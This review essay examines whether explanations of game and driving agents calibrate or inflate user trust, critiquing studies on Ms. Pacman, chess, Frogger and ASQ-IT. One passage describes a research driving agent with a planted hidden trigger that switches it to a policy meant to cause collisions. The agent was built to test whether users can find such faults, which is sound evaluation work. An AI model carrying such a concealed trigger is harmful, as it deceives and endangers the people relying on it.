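# Do Explanations of Game and Robot Agents Calibrate User Trust or Inflate It?

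## Trust, reliance and what it means for them to be calibrated

An agent is a program or robot that chooses a sequence of actions, such as moves in a video game, steering and braking in a driving simulator, or lifting and passing parts beside a worker on an assembly line. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The policy is often a neural network, which engineers usually train by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when things go well (points scored, distance covered without a crash), and a training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. No person writes the rule down, so an engineer can watch the agent win a hundred games and still not know why it took a particular action.

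People nonetheless have to make decisions about these agents: which of two to use, when to take the wheel back, whether to follow a suggested move. To help them, researchers have developed ways of explaining what an agent does. Five kinds of explanation come up repeatedly in tests with users:

- A policy summary is a short selection of the agent's behaviour, often a handful of video clips, meant to show how it acts in general.
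- A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of the input, such as regions of the game screen, that most affected the agent's action.
- A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise.
- A reward-based explanation breaks down the reward that the agent expects from an action, for instance into points gained and damage risked.
- A written rationale gives a reason for the action in a sentence or two.

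*Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) points out that a supervisor who knows an agent was right in 99% of its tests still cannot tell whether the present case is one of the 1% where it goes wrong. An explanation might help the supervisor tell, but it might also just make the agent look competent, in which case people will rely on it more whether or not it deserves it. To distinguish these outcomes, we need to separate trusting an agent, relying on it and feeling sure about it, because these are different things and researchers measure them differently.

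### Trust, reliance and confidence

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treated reliance as behaviour. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the agent, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes rely on an automated aid more than they trust it, simply to reduce their own workload, according to *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller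 (2023).

Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it. Sixteen of those 96 studies used the same published questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, while others asked a single question. Such ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, by Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), 418 people rated how much they trusted an AI system's predictions, and how trustworthy and how accurate those predictions were. The three ratings correlated at .87 to .93, so the questions may have measured a single impression.

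Researchers measure reliance by recording what people do, such as whether they accept a suggestion, hand over a task or leave the agent in control. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation, where the person can follow or reject each suggestion, from delegation, where the person has to accept or reject the system as a whole. People cooperate with a chess adviser by deciding whether to rely on it at each move, but they mostly delegate to a self-driving car, and have more to lose if they have misjudged it.

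Confidence is how sure a person is of their own answer about an agent, such as which goal it is pursuing or which of two agents will score higher. Researchers usually ask people to rate their confidence alongside each answer, so they can compare how sure people were with how often they were right. A person can be confident without trusting the agent, for example when they are certain that it is bad. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, eight of which collected users' confidence in their own decisions. They caution that neither trust nor confidence ratings show whether people rely on the right advice.

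### Matching trust to the agent

Lee and See opened with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills, however, rejected automated controllers and gave up much of their potential benefit. Because some operators needed to trust automation more and others less, Lee and See did not treat trust as something to maximise.

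A person's trust in a system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who wrote in 1987 that a supervisor must learn to match trust to the machine's trustworthiness and then use the machine accordingly.

Lee and See added two properties that matter a good deal for explanations, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If one agent wins 70% of its games and another wins 30%, a person who expects each to win half is right on average but can't use that trust to choose between them. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, give the example of a semi-autonomous vehicle with plenty of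 training data from highways and little from cities. A well-informed user would trust it on the highway and watch it closely in the city. They argue that a robot's explanations should bring trust into line with its real abilities, and they recommend pairing a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as how often people comply.

Reliance is calibrated when it is high where the agent is good and low where it is bad. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions can be extended to whole agents. A driver overrelies by letting an agent drive when it drives worse than the driver would, and underrelies by taking over from an agent that drives better.

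Measuring how often people agree with an agent cannot establish which of these is happening, because it ignores whether the advice was correct. Eight of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported this agreement rate, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing the advice, which has the same limitation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out that agreement is not evidence of reliance if the person had already reached the same answer alone. This is why 20 of the 22 studies had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. It is also why researchers score the same behaviour differently. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong, an older scheme, used in ten of the studies, counts this as overreliance. A stricter scheme, also used in ten, excludes the case because the advice may have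 had no effect. Asking for an answer before and after the advice works better in a quiz than in a moving car, where people rarely have time to commit to an action of their own before the agent acts.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most often test whether trust matches capability by comparing trust in a reliable system with trust in an unreliable one, and call trust calibrated if people trust the reliable one more. This comparison is only relative, so people may rank two agents correctly and still think far too well of the weaker one. Eighteen of the 96 studies used a measure of reliance, for instance by calculating how many cases a sensible person would have handed to the aid and measuring how far participants deviated from that number.

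In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Benk and Sokol object to using calibration as the standard. They argue that it presupposes that someone knows which outputs were correct, that the benchmark doesn't change, and that the options and aims were settled before anyone used the system. In their example, a hiker at a fork asks a tool for directions and takes the path it correctly identifies as shorter. The path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. A measure that counts reliance on correct advice would score this as a success. Benk and Sokol also object that researchers measure calibration through isolated recommendations, although trust changes over time.

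They accept that the approach works for well-defined problems. Most games fit that description because their rules, legal moves and scoring are known in advance, so the objection is probably less serious for research on game agents than for research on, say, medical advice. It still applies, though, because the right move in the middle of a game is often unknown, and researchers have to supply one, perhaps by using a stronger player's choice. For a robot that shares a workspace with people, it can be even harder to say what the right action was.

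### Accepting more, or telling right from wrong

An explanation can raise people's reliance on everything the agent does, or it can widen the gap between their reliance on right actions and on wrong ones. Both show up as higher acceptance of right actions, so a researcher who looks only at right actions cannot tell the two effects apart.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, followed them in treating advice-taking as a detection task. In this model, each of the agent's actions gives the user an impression of how good the action is. Correct actions look better on average than incorrect ones, but the impressions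 form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for correct actions a little to the right. The user sets a cutoff and accepts any action that looks better than that.

Moving the cutoff is called a criterion shift. A user who lowers it accepts more right actions and more wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, and the usual symbol for it is d':

d' = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

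The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A user who accepts right and wrong actions equally often has a d' of zero. The position of the cutoff has its own formula:

c = −½ × [z(acceptance when right) + z(acceptance when wrong)]

A negative c means a general lean towards accepting, and a positive c means a lean towards rejecting. An explanation that only inflates trust lowers c and barely changes d', while one that improves calibration raises d'.

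Subtracting one percentage from the other is fine for many purposes, and the result is easier to read than d'. But the gap shrinks as both rates approach 100%, even if the person's ability to see the difference has not changed, and d' corrects for this. For someone who accepts everything, however, z(100%) is infinite, so researchers adjust extreme values. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials, so with ten trials 100% becomes 95%. When each participant saw only a few actions, this adjustment can change d' noticeably.

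Outside games, at least, people's sensitivity to bad advice seems to be low. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, hotel reviews and suspected deepfakes with AI advice. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Under the formula, those pooled rates give a d' of roughly 0.4 and a clear lean towards rejecting advice. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions in which the AI explained its judgment, and found no consistent rise in sensitivity or drop in the cutoff. However, these were one-off judgments, whereas an agent's action can look sensible when it is taken and fail twenty moves later.

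### An invented example

These invented numbers show how much the difference between inflating and calibrating trust can matter. Without an explanation, a user accepts 60% of an agent's right actions and 40% of its wrong ones. An inflating explanation raises these rates to 80% and 65%. A calibrating explanation also raises the first to 80%, but lowers the second to 25%. The assumptions are that rejecting a wrong action always leads to the right one, that a right action is never taken once rejected, and that the acceptance rates don't depend on how good the agent is.

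Suppose an agent is right 70 times in 100. Without an explanation, the user accepts 42 of the 70 right actions and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones, for 60 correct outcomes. With the inflating explanation, the user accepts 56 of the right actions but rejects only 10.5 of the wrong ones, for 66.5 correct outcomes. The remaining figures are in the table.

| | Accepts right actions | Accepts wrong actions | d' | Correct outcomes, agent right 70 times in 100 | Correct outcomes, agent right 30 times in 100 |
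|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60 | 60 |
| Inflating explanation | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| Calibrating explanation | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | 78.5 | 76.5 |

With the strong agent, both explanations look like improvements. A researcher who tested only that agent could truthfully report that the inflating explanation raised trust, reliance and performance. With the weak agent, the same explanation gives the user 11.5 fewer correct outcomes per 100. The user's judgment is the same in both columns. Shifting the cutoff alone, with d' unchanged, would have raised acceptance of wrong actions from 40% to about 63%, so the shift accounts for almost all of the rise to the invented 65%.

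The gain with the strong agent is also unimpressive, because a user who accepted every action without looking would get 70 correct outcomes, more than the user with the inflating explanation. Accepting every action from the weak agent would give only 30. Only the calibrating explanation lets the user beat both blind acceptance of the strong agent and blind rejection of the weak one.

The inflating explanation gains 20 outcomes for every 100 right actions and loses 25 for every 100 wrong ones, so with these figures it helps whenever the agent is right more than about 56% of the time. Berger and colleagues find the same pattern with a fuller model that also includes how often the person would have been right alone. Accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when it is less accurate.

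To distinguish inflated trust from calibrated trust, a study has to vary the agent's quality or the correctness of its actions. Wischnewski and colleagues required only that studies in their survey define the system's ability, though ideally they would also vary it. They excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but had no information about what the system could do, because a rise in trust cannot be judged without that information.

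Final scores alone may not reveal inflated trust, even when a study varies the agent's quality. The example assumed that a user who rejects a wrong action always finds the right one, which is optimistic for a game with dozens of legal moves. If the user finds it only half the time, the weak agent yields 39 correct outcomes without an explanation and about 36 with the inflating one. The loss falls from 11.5 to under 3, small enough for an ordinary user study to miss, though the user accepts as many bad actions as before. Acceptance rates, calculated separately for the agent's right and wrong actions, would still show the problem.

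## How sure users are of what a game agent is doing, and how often they are right

To judge whether an agent plays or drives well, people need some idea of what it is trying to do. Someone who mistakes an aggressive driving agent for a cautious one will leave it in control at the wrong moments. Confidence matters too, because people who are sure of a wrong answer have no reason to keep watching the agent, as they might if they knew they were guessing.

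### Naming a Ms. Pacman agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent was after (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They used the Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them as well. The researchers trained one agent for each of four goals by rewarding different things:

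- Eat dots: one point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: one point for each pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: half a point for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: minus half a point for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

They then recruited 100 people online and asked each 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. Every question paired a moment from the game with an explanation of an agent's behaviour at that moment. Participants chose the goal they thought the agent was pursuing and rated their confidence from "very unconfident" to "very confident". There were four goals to choose from, so someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

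Participants named the agent's goal correctly most often, 53.0% of the time, when they saw a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training and what it went on to do. They were right 34.9% of the time with a chart and description forecasting the agent's rewards over the next 40 time steps, 28.7% with a sentence stating its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. With the video, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with between five and nine for the other three methods. About five would be expected to do so by guessing.

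With the reward forecast, participants identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time but were close to chance on the other three goals. Only that agent received negative rewards, so they could pick it out just by looking for a minus sign. The next-action sentence also had one good result, 46.5% for the survival goal, but part of this is probably a habit of giving that answer, because participants chose survival more often than any other goal (144 times out of 400). With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often took the agent that was trying to lose a life for one that was eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that matter to a neural network for a given goal differ from those people think matter.

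These scores apply to one task, which asked about long-term goals and so favoured explanations that look ahead. A saliency map might do better on a narrower question, such as whether the agent is reacting to a particular ghost. Towers had also helped develop three of the four methods, including the two that did best.

### Confidence and accuracy

The table gives the share of right answers at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

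| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past play | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
| Next action in words | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

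With the video, people who felt surer were right more often, if we ignore the five answers in the first column. "Very confident" answers were right 60.3% of the time. With the next-action sentence, only 10 of the 48 "very confident" answers were right (20.8%), when guessing would have given 12. I would be wary of saying that accuracy falls here as confidence rises, as Towers and colleagues do, because the three middle columns are almost identical and the high figure on the left is based on nine answers.

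Hmm.

The safer reading is that, with the next-action sentence, people's confidence carried no information about whether they were right.

Participants were nonetheless fairly confident. They rated 55% of their answers with the next-action sentence "confident" or "very confident", and 27.7% of those answers were right. With the reward forecast, they gave these ratings to only 45% of their answers, but 36.7% were right. Their overall ratings of the methods show the same mismatch. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal, they gave the next-action sentence 3.50, almost the same as the video at 3.56. The reward forecast came last at 3.01, despite having the second-highest accuracy. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, had warned that ratings of confidence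 or understanding show users' opinions, not whether an explanation works.

It is harder to say whether all these people were overconfident, because "confident" does not correspond to any particular percentage. Someone who is right 56% of the time on a four-way choice could reasonably call themselves confident. Overconfidence is clearer with the saliency map, where participants gave 188 confident or very confident answers and 23.9% of those answers were right.

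Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, found that people who were given two kinds of explanation in a driving simulation judged agents more accurately than people given one, but were no more confident. They trained three agents that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and asked participants which of these an agent gave more weight to. One group watched videos contrasting the agent's action with its second choice, another saw bars that broke down the expected reward, and a third got both. Among 115 participants, these groups made 42%, 45% and 64% of the comparisons correctly, respectively, against 31% for people who saw only a summary of the agent's behaviour. The three groups' average confidence was 4.04, 3.80 and 4.03 out of five, with no significant differences.

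In a second study, 49 people tried all three versions. They were again most accurate, at 63%, with both explanations together, but 26 of them ranked that combination last. Amitai and colleagues give no confidence figure for the summary-only group, so we can't tell from their results whether explanations made people more confident.

### Why a clear sentence can leave the goal open

Participants may have rated the next-action method so highly because a sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand. But suppose a ghost is approaching from the right and there are dots and an energy pill on the left. The agent would go left whether its goal was to get dots, get pills or survive, so the sentence is evidence against only one of the four goals.

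There is a way to put numbers on this. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, worked with a goal recogniser, a program that watches a player's moves and estimates which goal they are heading for. To explain its estimates, they used a quantity called the weight of evidence. If the goals were equally likely to begin with, the weight of evidence for goal g over goal g′, given the observed moves O, is

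woe(g/g′) = log [P(g | O) / P(g′ | O)]

A weight of evidence of zero means that the moves favour neither goal. In one example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three goals, and its first four moves lie on the best route to all three, so every weight is zero. The fifth move leads away from goal 1. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), an extended version of the work, reports that the recogniser then gives goals 2 and 3 a probability of 0.36 each and goal 1 a probability of 0.27. The weight of evidence for goal 2 over goal 1 is now about 0.28, and two moves later it is 0.69, which makes goal 2 twice as likely as goal 1. Goals 2 and 3 stay equally likely until the eighth move, when a weight of 0.18 makes goal 2 about 1.2 times as likely as goal 3.

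Even someone who fully understood one of the first seven moves could not have told goal 2 from goal 3 from that move alone. A video shows many moves in a row, so evidence can build up. When it doesn't, people have to rely on their own ideas about how the game works. Towers and colleagues suspect that participants preferred to believe an agent was surviving or eating dots rather than trying to die. They also found that correct answers with the next-action sentence tended to take longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), possibly because participants who answered correctly stopped to imagine how the action might serve each goal. The other three methods showed no such difference.

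### Comparing people with and without explanations

Towers and colleagues conclude that the explanations caused people to overestimate their abilities, but their study had no group without explanations. This matters less for accuracy, because they paired each of their 20 game screens with explanations from all four agents. The screen alone therefore gave no clue to the right answer, and people without an explanation should have scored about 25%. But we don't know how confident those people would have been. They might have felt just as sure after looking at the screen, in which case the explanations did not inflate confidence. The researchers also mention that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, that there were no attention checks during the questions, and that the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals.

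In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles, first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or a written rationale. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence barely changed with the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of five, but rose to 3.81 with the explanation (p = 0.010). A rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is what trust inflation would look like, though the rise here is small. Nobody saw a puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from spending longer on it.

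The same paper contains a counterexample. When 80 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test, those who saw an AI's written explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They agreed with more of its right answers (89.2% vs. 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% vs. 27.5%). Perhaps it is easier to check a written argument against a written question than against a pattern of shapes.

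The two game-agent studies that had a comparison group both found that explanations improved understanding. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) asked 70 people to work out why an agent had failed to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional world, where the recipes called for ingredients like lava. The researchers caused the failures by training the agent in surroundings that never changed, then removing, moving or blocking an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to choose the right action. The researchers made these pictures with a reverse world model, a network they trained to predict the previous state from a later state and the action that led to it.

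Participants made their diagnosis by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Those who saw explanations were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who did not. The explanation group did better in all four scenarios, but in the hardest one, where the missing object was not essential to the recipe, only 27% of that group found the cause, compared with 3% of the other group. The explanation group did not take significantly longer than the other group.

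Singh and colleagues measured trust separately with a questionnaire after the four scenarios. Trust was higher in the explanation group (p ≈ 0.034). More trust in the agent would be hard to justify, since it had failed every time. But one item was "I am wary of the tool", and some participants may have taken "the tool" to mean the error reports rather than the agent. The reports did help participants, so trusting them would have been reasonable.

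Alshehri and colleagues made the other comparison, testing their explanations on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to target squares. Sixty people watched six short clips of unfinished games, saw the recogniser's output and predicted the player's goal. Half also received an explanation of why the recogniser favoured one goal over another. The explanation group predicted better (p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold). They also rated the recogniser as significantly more reliable (p = 0.04) and safer (p = 0.02), but their ratings of its predictability (p = 0.18) and their confidence in it (p = 0.12) were not significantly higher. None of these four results meets the threshold of 0.0125 that a standard correction for testing four items would require. The researchers also excluded the answers of 22 people who finished in under two minutes, and it is unclear from the paper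 whether the 60 include them.

Neither study varied the agent's quality. The coffee-making agent failed in every scenario, and both Sokoban groups saw output from the same recogniser. The studies therefore cannot show whether the extra trust was calibrated or inflated.

### Letting people test their own guesses

In all of these studies, researchers or their programs decided what participants saw. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a system that lets users request clips of the agent's behavior. They choose conditions from drop-down menus, for instance that a car should start in lane 1 behind another car and finish in lane 4, and the system searches recordings of the agent for clips that match.

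A study of ASQ-IT used a driving agent with a hidden fault. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, then switched to a second policy meant to cause a collision. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI watched two videos of the fault, guessed what triggered it and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Eight of them then tested their guesses with ASQ-IT, while the other five looked through a policy summary of 40 clips that an algorithm had ranked by importance. Everyone then gave a final answer and a new confidence rating.

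Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence in a way the researchers considered justified. Two became more confident after finding the right trigger, and four became less confident because they had to revise their guess or realised they had not found the exact answer. Of the other two, one had confirmed the right trigger and stayed equally confident, and the other became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

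That is a much better match between confidence and evidence than most of the Ms. Pacman players showed, but it comes from eight people. An exact 95% confidence interval for six out of eight runs from about 35% to 97%. Amitai and colleagues take the finding "with a grain of salt" because the sample was small and people differ a lot in how confident they tend to be. The first author also sat with each participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would have been alone.

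It is also unclear whether asking questions made the difference, because four of the five people with the policy summary adjusted their confidence justifiably too. Three of them became less sure because they could not find the clips they needed. A longer version of *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) gives individual scores, with three points for the exact trigger and none for an unrelated answer. The ASQ-IT users' average rose from 1.0 to 1.88 while they tested their guesses, and the summary users' average fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Four of the five summary users included the right trigger in their first guesses, but three of the five later rejected it for a vaguer answer that was only partly right. One summary user said that even 100 videos of the same behaviour would not help, because they needed a way to refute their guess.

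## Explanations that carry no useful information

In the coffee-making and Sokoban studies, people who received explanations rated the system higher on some questions about trust than people who received none. The content of the explanations may have raised those ratings, but people may also trust a system more simply because it offers an explanation. Drug trials compare a drug with a placebo for a similar reason, since patients often feel better after taking any pill. Researchers can likewise compare a real explanation with a placebic explanation, a statement in the form of an explanation that gives no useful information.

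A full comparison needs three groups, given no explanation, a placebic
explanation or an informative one. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of getting any explanation, and comparing the last two shows the effect of its content. If both kinds of explanation raise trust equally, the increase does not depend on the content. The content might still help people tell right actions from wrong ones without changing their average trust.

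A placebic explanation such as "This is the best move available" fits a strong move and a blunder equally well, so it gives the user no way to tell them apart. It can lower the user's cutoff for accepting actions, but it should not raise d', the user's ability to distinguish good actions from bad ones, unless it prompts people to study the position more carefully. Any rise in acceptance is therefore almost entirely trust inflation.

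The idea that an explanation can work without carrying useful information comes from *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action* (1978), by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the favour was small, adding "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as giving a real reason, even though it told people nothing new. When the experimenter had a lot of pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

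Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2019 with a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. According to *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), placebic explanations raised perceived trust and understandability about as much as real ones did, though the study was small. Following a poor diet tip once does little harm, so the study resembles the small favour at the photocopier more than the large one.

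### Empty explanations of chess moves

Shymanski and colleagues ran the three-group comparison with chess puzzles. They recruited people online who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles. Each puzzle had one correct two-move sequence, which used a fork (one piece attacks two others at once) or a pin (a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it).

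During practice, when a participant chose a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one in a chat box. One group got only the recommendation. A second group, the placebic group, also got a sentence such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing because they already knew that the agent recommended the best move. The third group got an explanation that the researchers call actionable, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. During the test, all participants had to find the moves without the agent's help.

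The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and accuracy:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum two moves and took 30 seconds would score 0.129.

| Explanation | Mean practice score | Mean test score | Change | Test attempts analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% | 63 of 111 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% | 70 of 125 |
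| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% | 75 of 135 |

In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (0.129 vs. 0.102, p = 0.024). For someone who makes no mistakes, that difference is equivalent to taking 30 seconds instead of 48. People seem to have learned something about forks and pins from the actionable explanations that they could use on their own.

The placebic group did better in practice than the group without explanations (p = 0.024), but its performance then dropped the most in the test. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the empty explanations gave people confidence in the agent and in themselves, and warn that such explanations could do more harm than good. But they did not measure confidence, and they report no significant difference in test performance between the placebic group and the group without explanations. The actionable group's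 lead over the group without explanations was also not significant. The test therefore gives some evidence that useful explanations are better than empty ones, but it does not show that empty explanations are worse than none.

Even that evidence depends on heavy filtering. The researchers dropped attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of the 371 test attempts (44%), but only 26 of the 959 practice attempts. The filter removed similar shares from all three groups, so it did not obviously favour one. However, it removed attempts by people who tried hard and failed as well as by people who clicked at random, and failing a puzzle suggests that a person has not learned the tactic. The analysis also appears to treat the 208 remaining attempts as independent, although only 70 people made them, which would make the p-values too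 small.

The paper's main claim, as stated in its abstract, is that most explanations, "regardless of quality or correctness, will increase user satisfaction". Its data do not support this. After the test, 96 people rated their agreement with nine statements, and the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504), satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.851) or ratings of explanatory power (p = 0.213). Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none. If anything, people who got no explanation seemed the most satisfied. The researchers suspect that the explanations were annoying, because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

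They nonetheless conclude that placebic and actionable explanations are equally satisfying, because they found no significant difference between the two. But with 32 people in one group and 35 in the other, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even if both groups had given identical average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended about half a standard deviation in either direction. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. By the same reasoning, giving no explanation would be as satisfying as giving either kind, which contradicts the abstract.

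The study better supports another of its claims, that satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge explanations, because the ratings did not reflect the difference in test scores. It cannot show whether empty explanations inflate trust, because it did not measure trust. The agent also never recommended a wrong move, so participants never needed the skill or effort to catch one.

### Explanations taken from another system

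Researchers can also give people an explanation that belongs to a different system, rather than removing an explanation's content. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, with a neural network that predicted Portuguese pupils' final school grades from details such as their absences and their parents' jobs. The network made one-off predictions, so it was not an agent like a game player or a robot.

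The researchers trained a good and a poor version of the network, with typical errors of 2.90 and 4.1 grade points. They explained the predictions with LIME, a popular method that shows which details pushed a prediction up or down. Each explanation came either from the network that had made the prediction (matching) or from the other network (mismatched). After practising on 30 pupils with feedback, each of the 167 participants predicted the grades of 30 more. They gave a first answer, saw the network's prediction and perhaps an explanation, then settled on a final answer. The researchers measured trust as the distance between the two answers.

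In Shafti and colleagues' study, people using the good network moved about as far after a mismatched explanation as after a matching one, so they did not seem to care which they got. People who saw no explanation of that network moved significantly further than people who saw a matching one (p < 0.05), and no other difference was significant. The results therefore give no sign that having an explanation made people trust the good network more. This contradicts the conclusion in the paper's discussion that having an explanation gave people's trust a "bonus", whatever its quality.

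Users of the poor network were more sensitive to explanation quality. They moved less after a mismatched explanation than after a matching one or none (p < 0.0001 for each). Perhaps people who have seen a system make mistakes read its explanations more critically. If so, users would be most likely to miss a bad explanation when the system has a good record.

The final answers also suggest that the explanations' content mattered when the network was good. People who saw matching explanations ended up closer to the true grades than people who saw mismatched ones (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.05). They had also moved less toward the network's answers than people who saw none, so their reliance on it looks better calibrated.

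These results call for caution because each combination of network and explanation had only about 28 participants, and the researchers tested differences across the 30 pupils rather than across participants. A few unusually stubborn or skilled people in one group could therefore have produced a significant result. The two networks also had the same design and learned from the same data, so a mismatched explanation may still have contained sensible reasons.

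### Reasons that fit the game but not the agent

A written rationale can describe a game accurately and still reveal nothing about the agent playing it. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) produced rationales for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. They asked 60 people to play and explain their moves aloud, then used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network that turns a game position and a move into the kind of reason a player might give. They acknowledge that such rationales do not necessarily reveal how an agent makes its decisions.

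In their first study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales. The network generated one, the researchers chose another as the best human explanation of the move, and the third was a random remark from the players. People said the network's rationales made them more confident in the frog's ability than the random remarks did, but they rated the chosen human explanations even higher.

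So the right form alone was not enough for a rationale, since the random remarks were also reasons in a player's own words. But the random remarks were a weak placebo, because some mentioned objects that were not on the screen and viewers could see that they were wrong. It is much harder to tell when "This move is the most advantageous" is wrong.

All five moves came from human players, so there was no trained agent for the rationales to describe. A network wrote the rationales afterwards, and people rated the character's ability based on them. Their increased confidence cannot have come from information about how an agent plays.

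In the second study, 65 other people compared short and detailed rationales for the same moves. When the frog moved right, for example, the short rationale was that there were cars in front and to the left, while the detailed one was that a central position gave more time to react. Forty-eight people said the detailed style made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the short style. Many thought the detailed rationales showed planning.

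The detailed rationales came from a network that took the whole board as input, and the short ones from a network that took only a seven-by-seven window around the frog. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a reinforcement learning agent can play Frogger well with only that window. If such an agent came with detailed rationales, users might believe it was using information from parts of the board outside its input.

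### Three robots with the same policy

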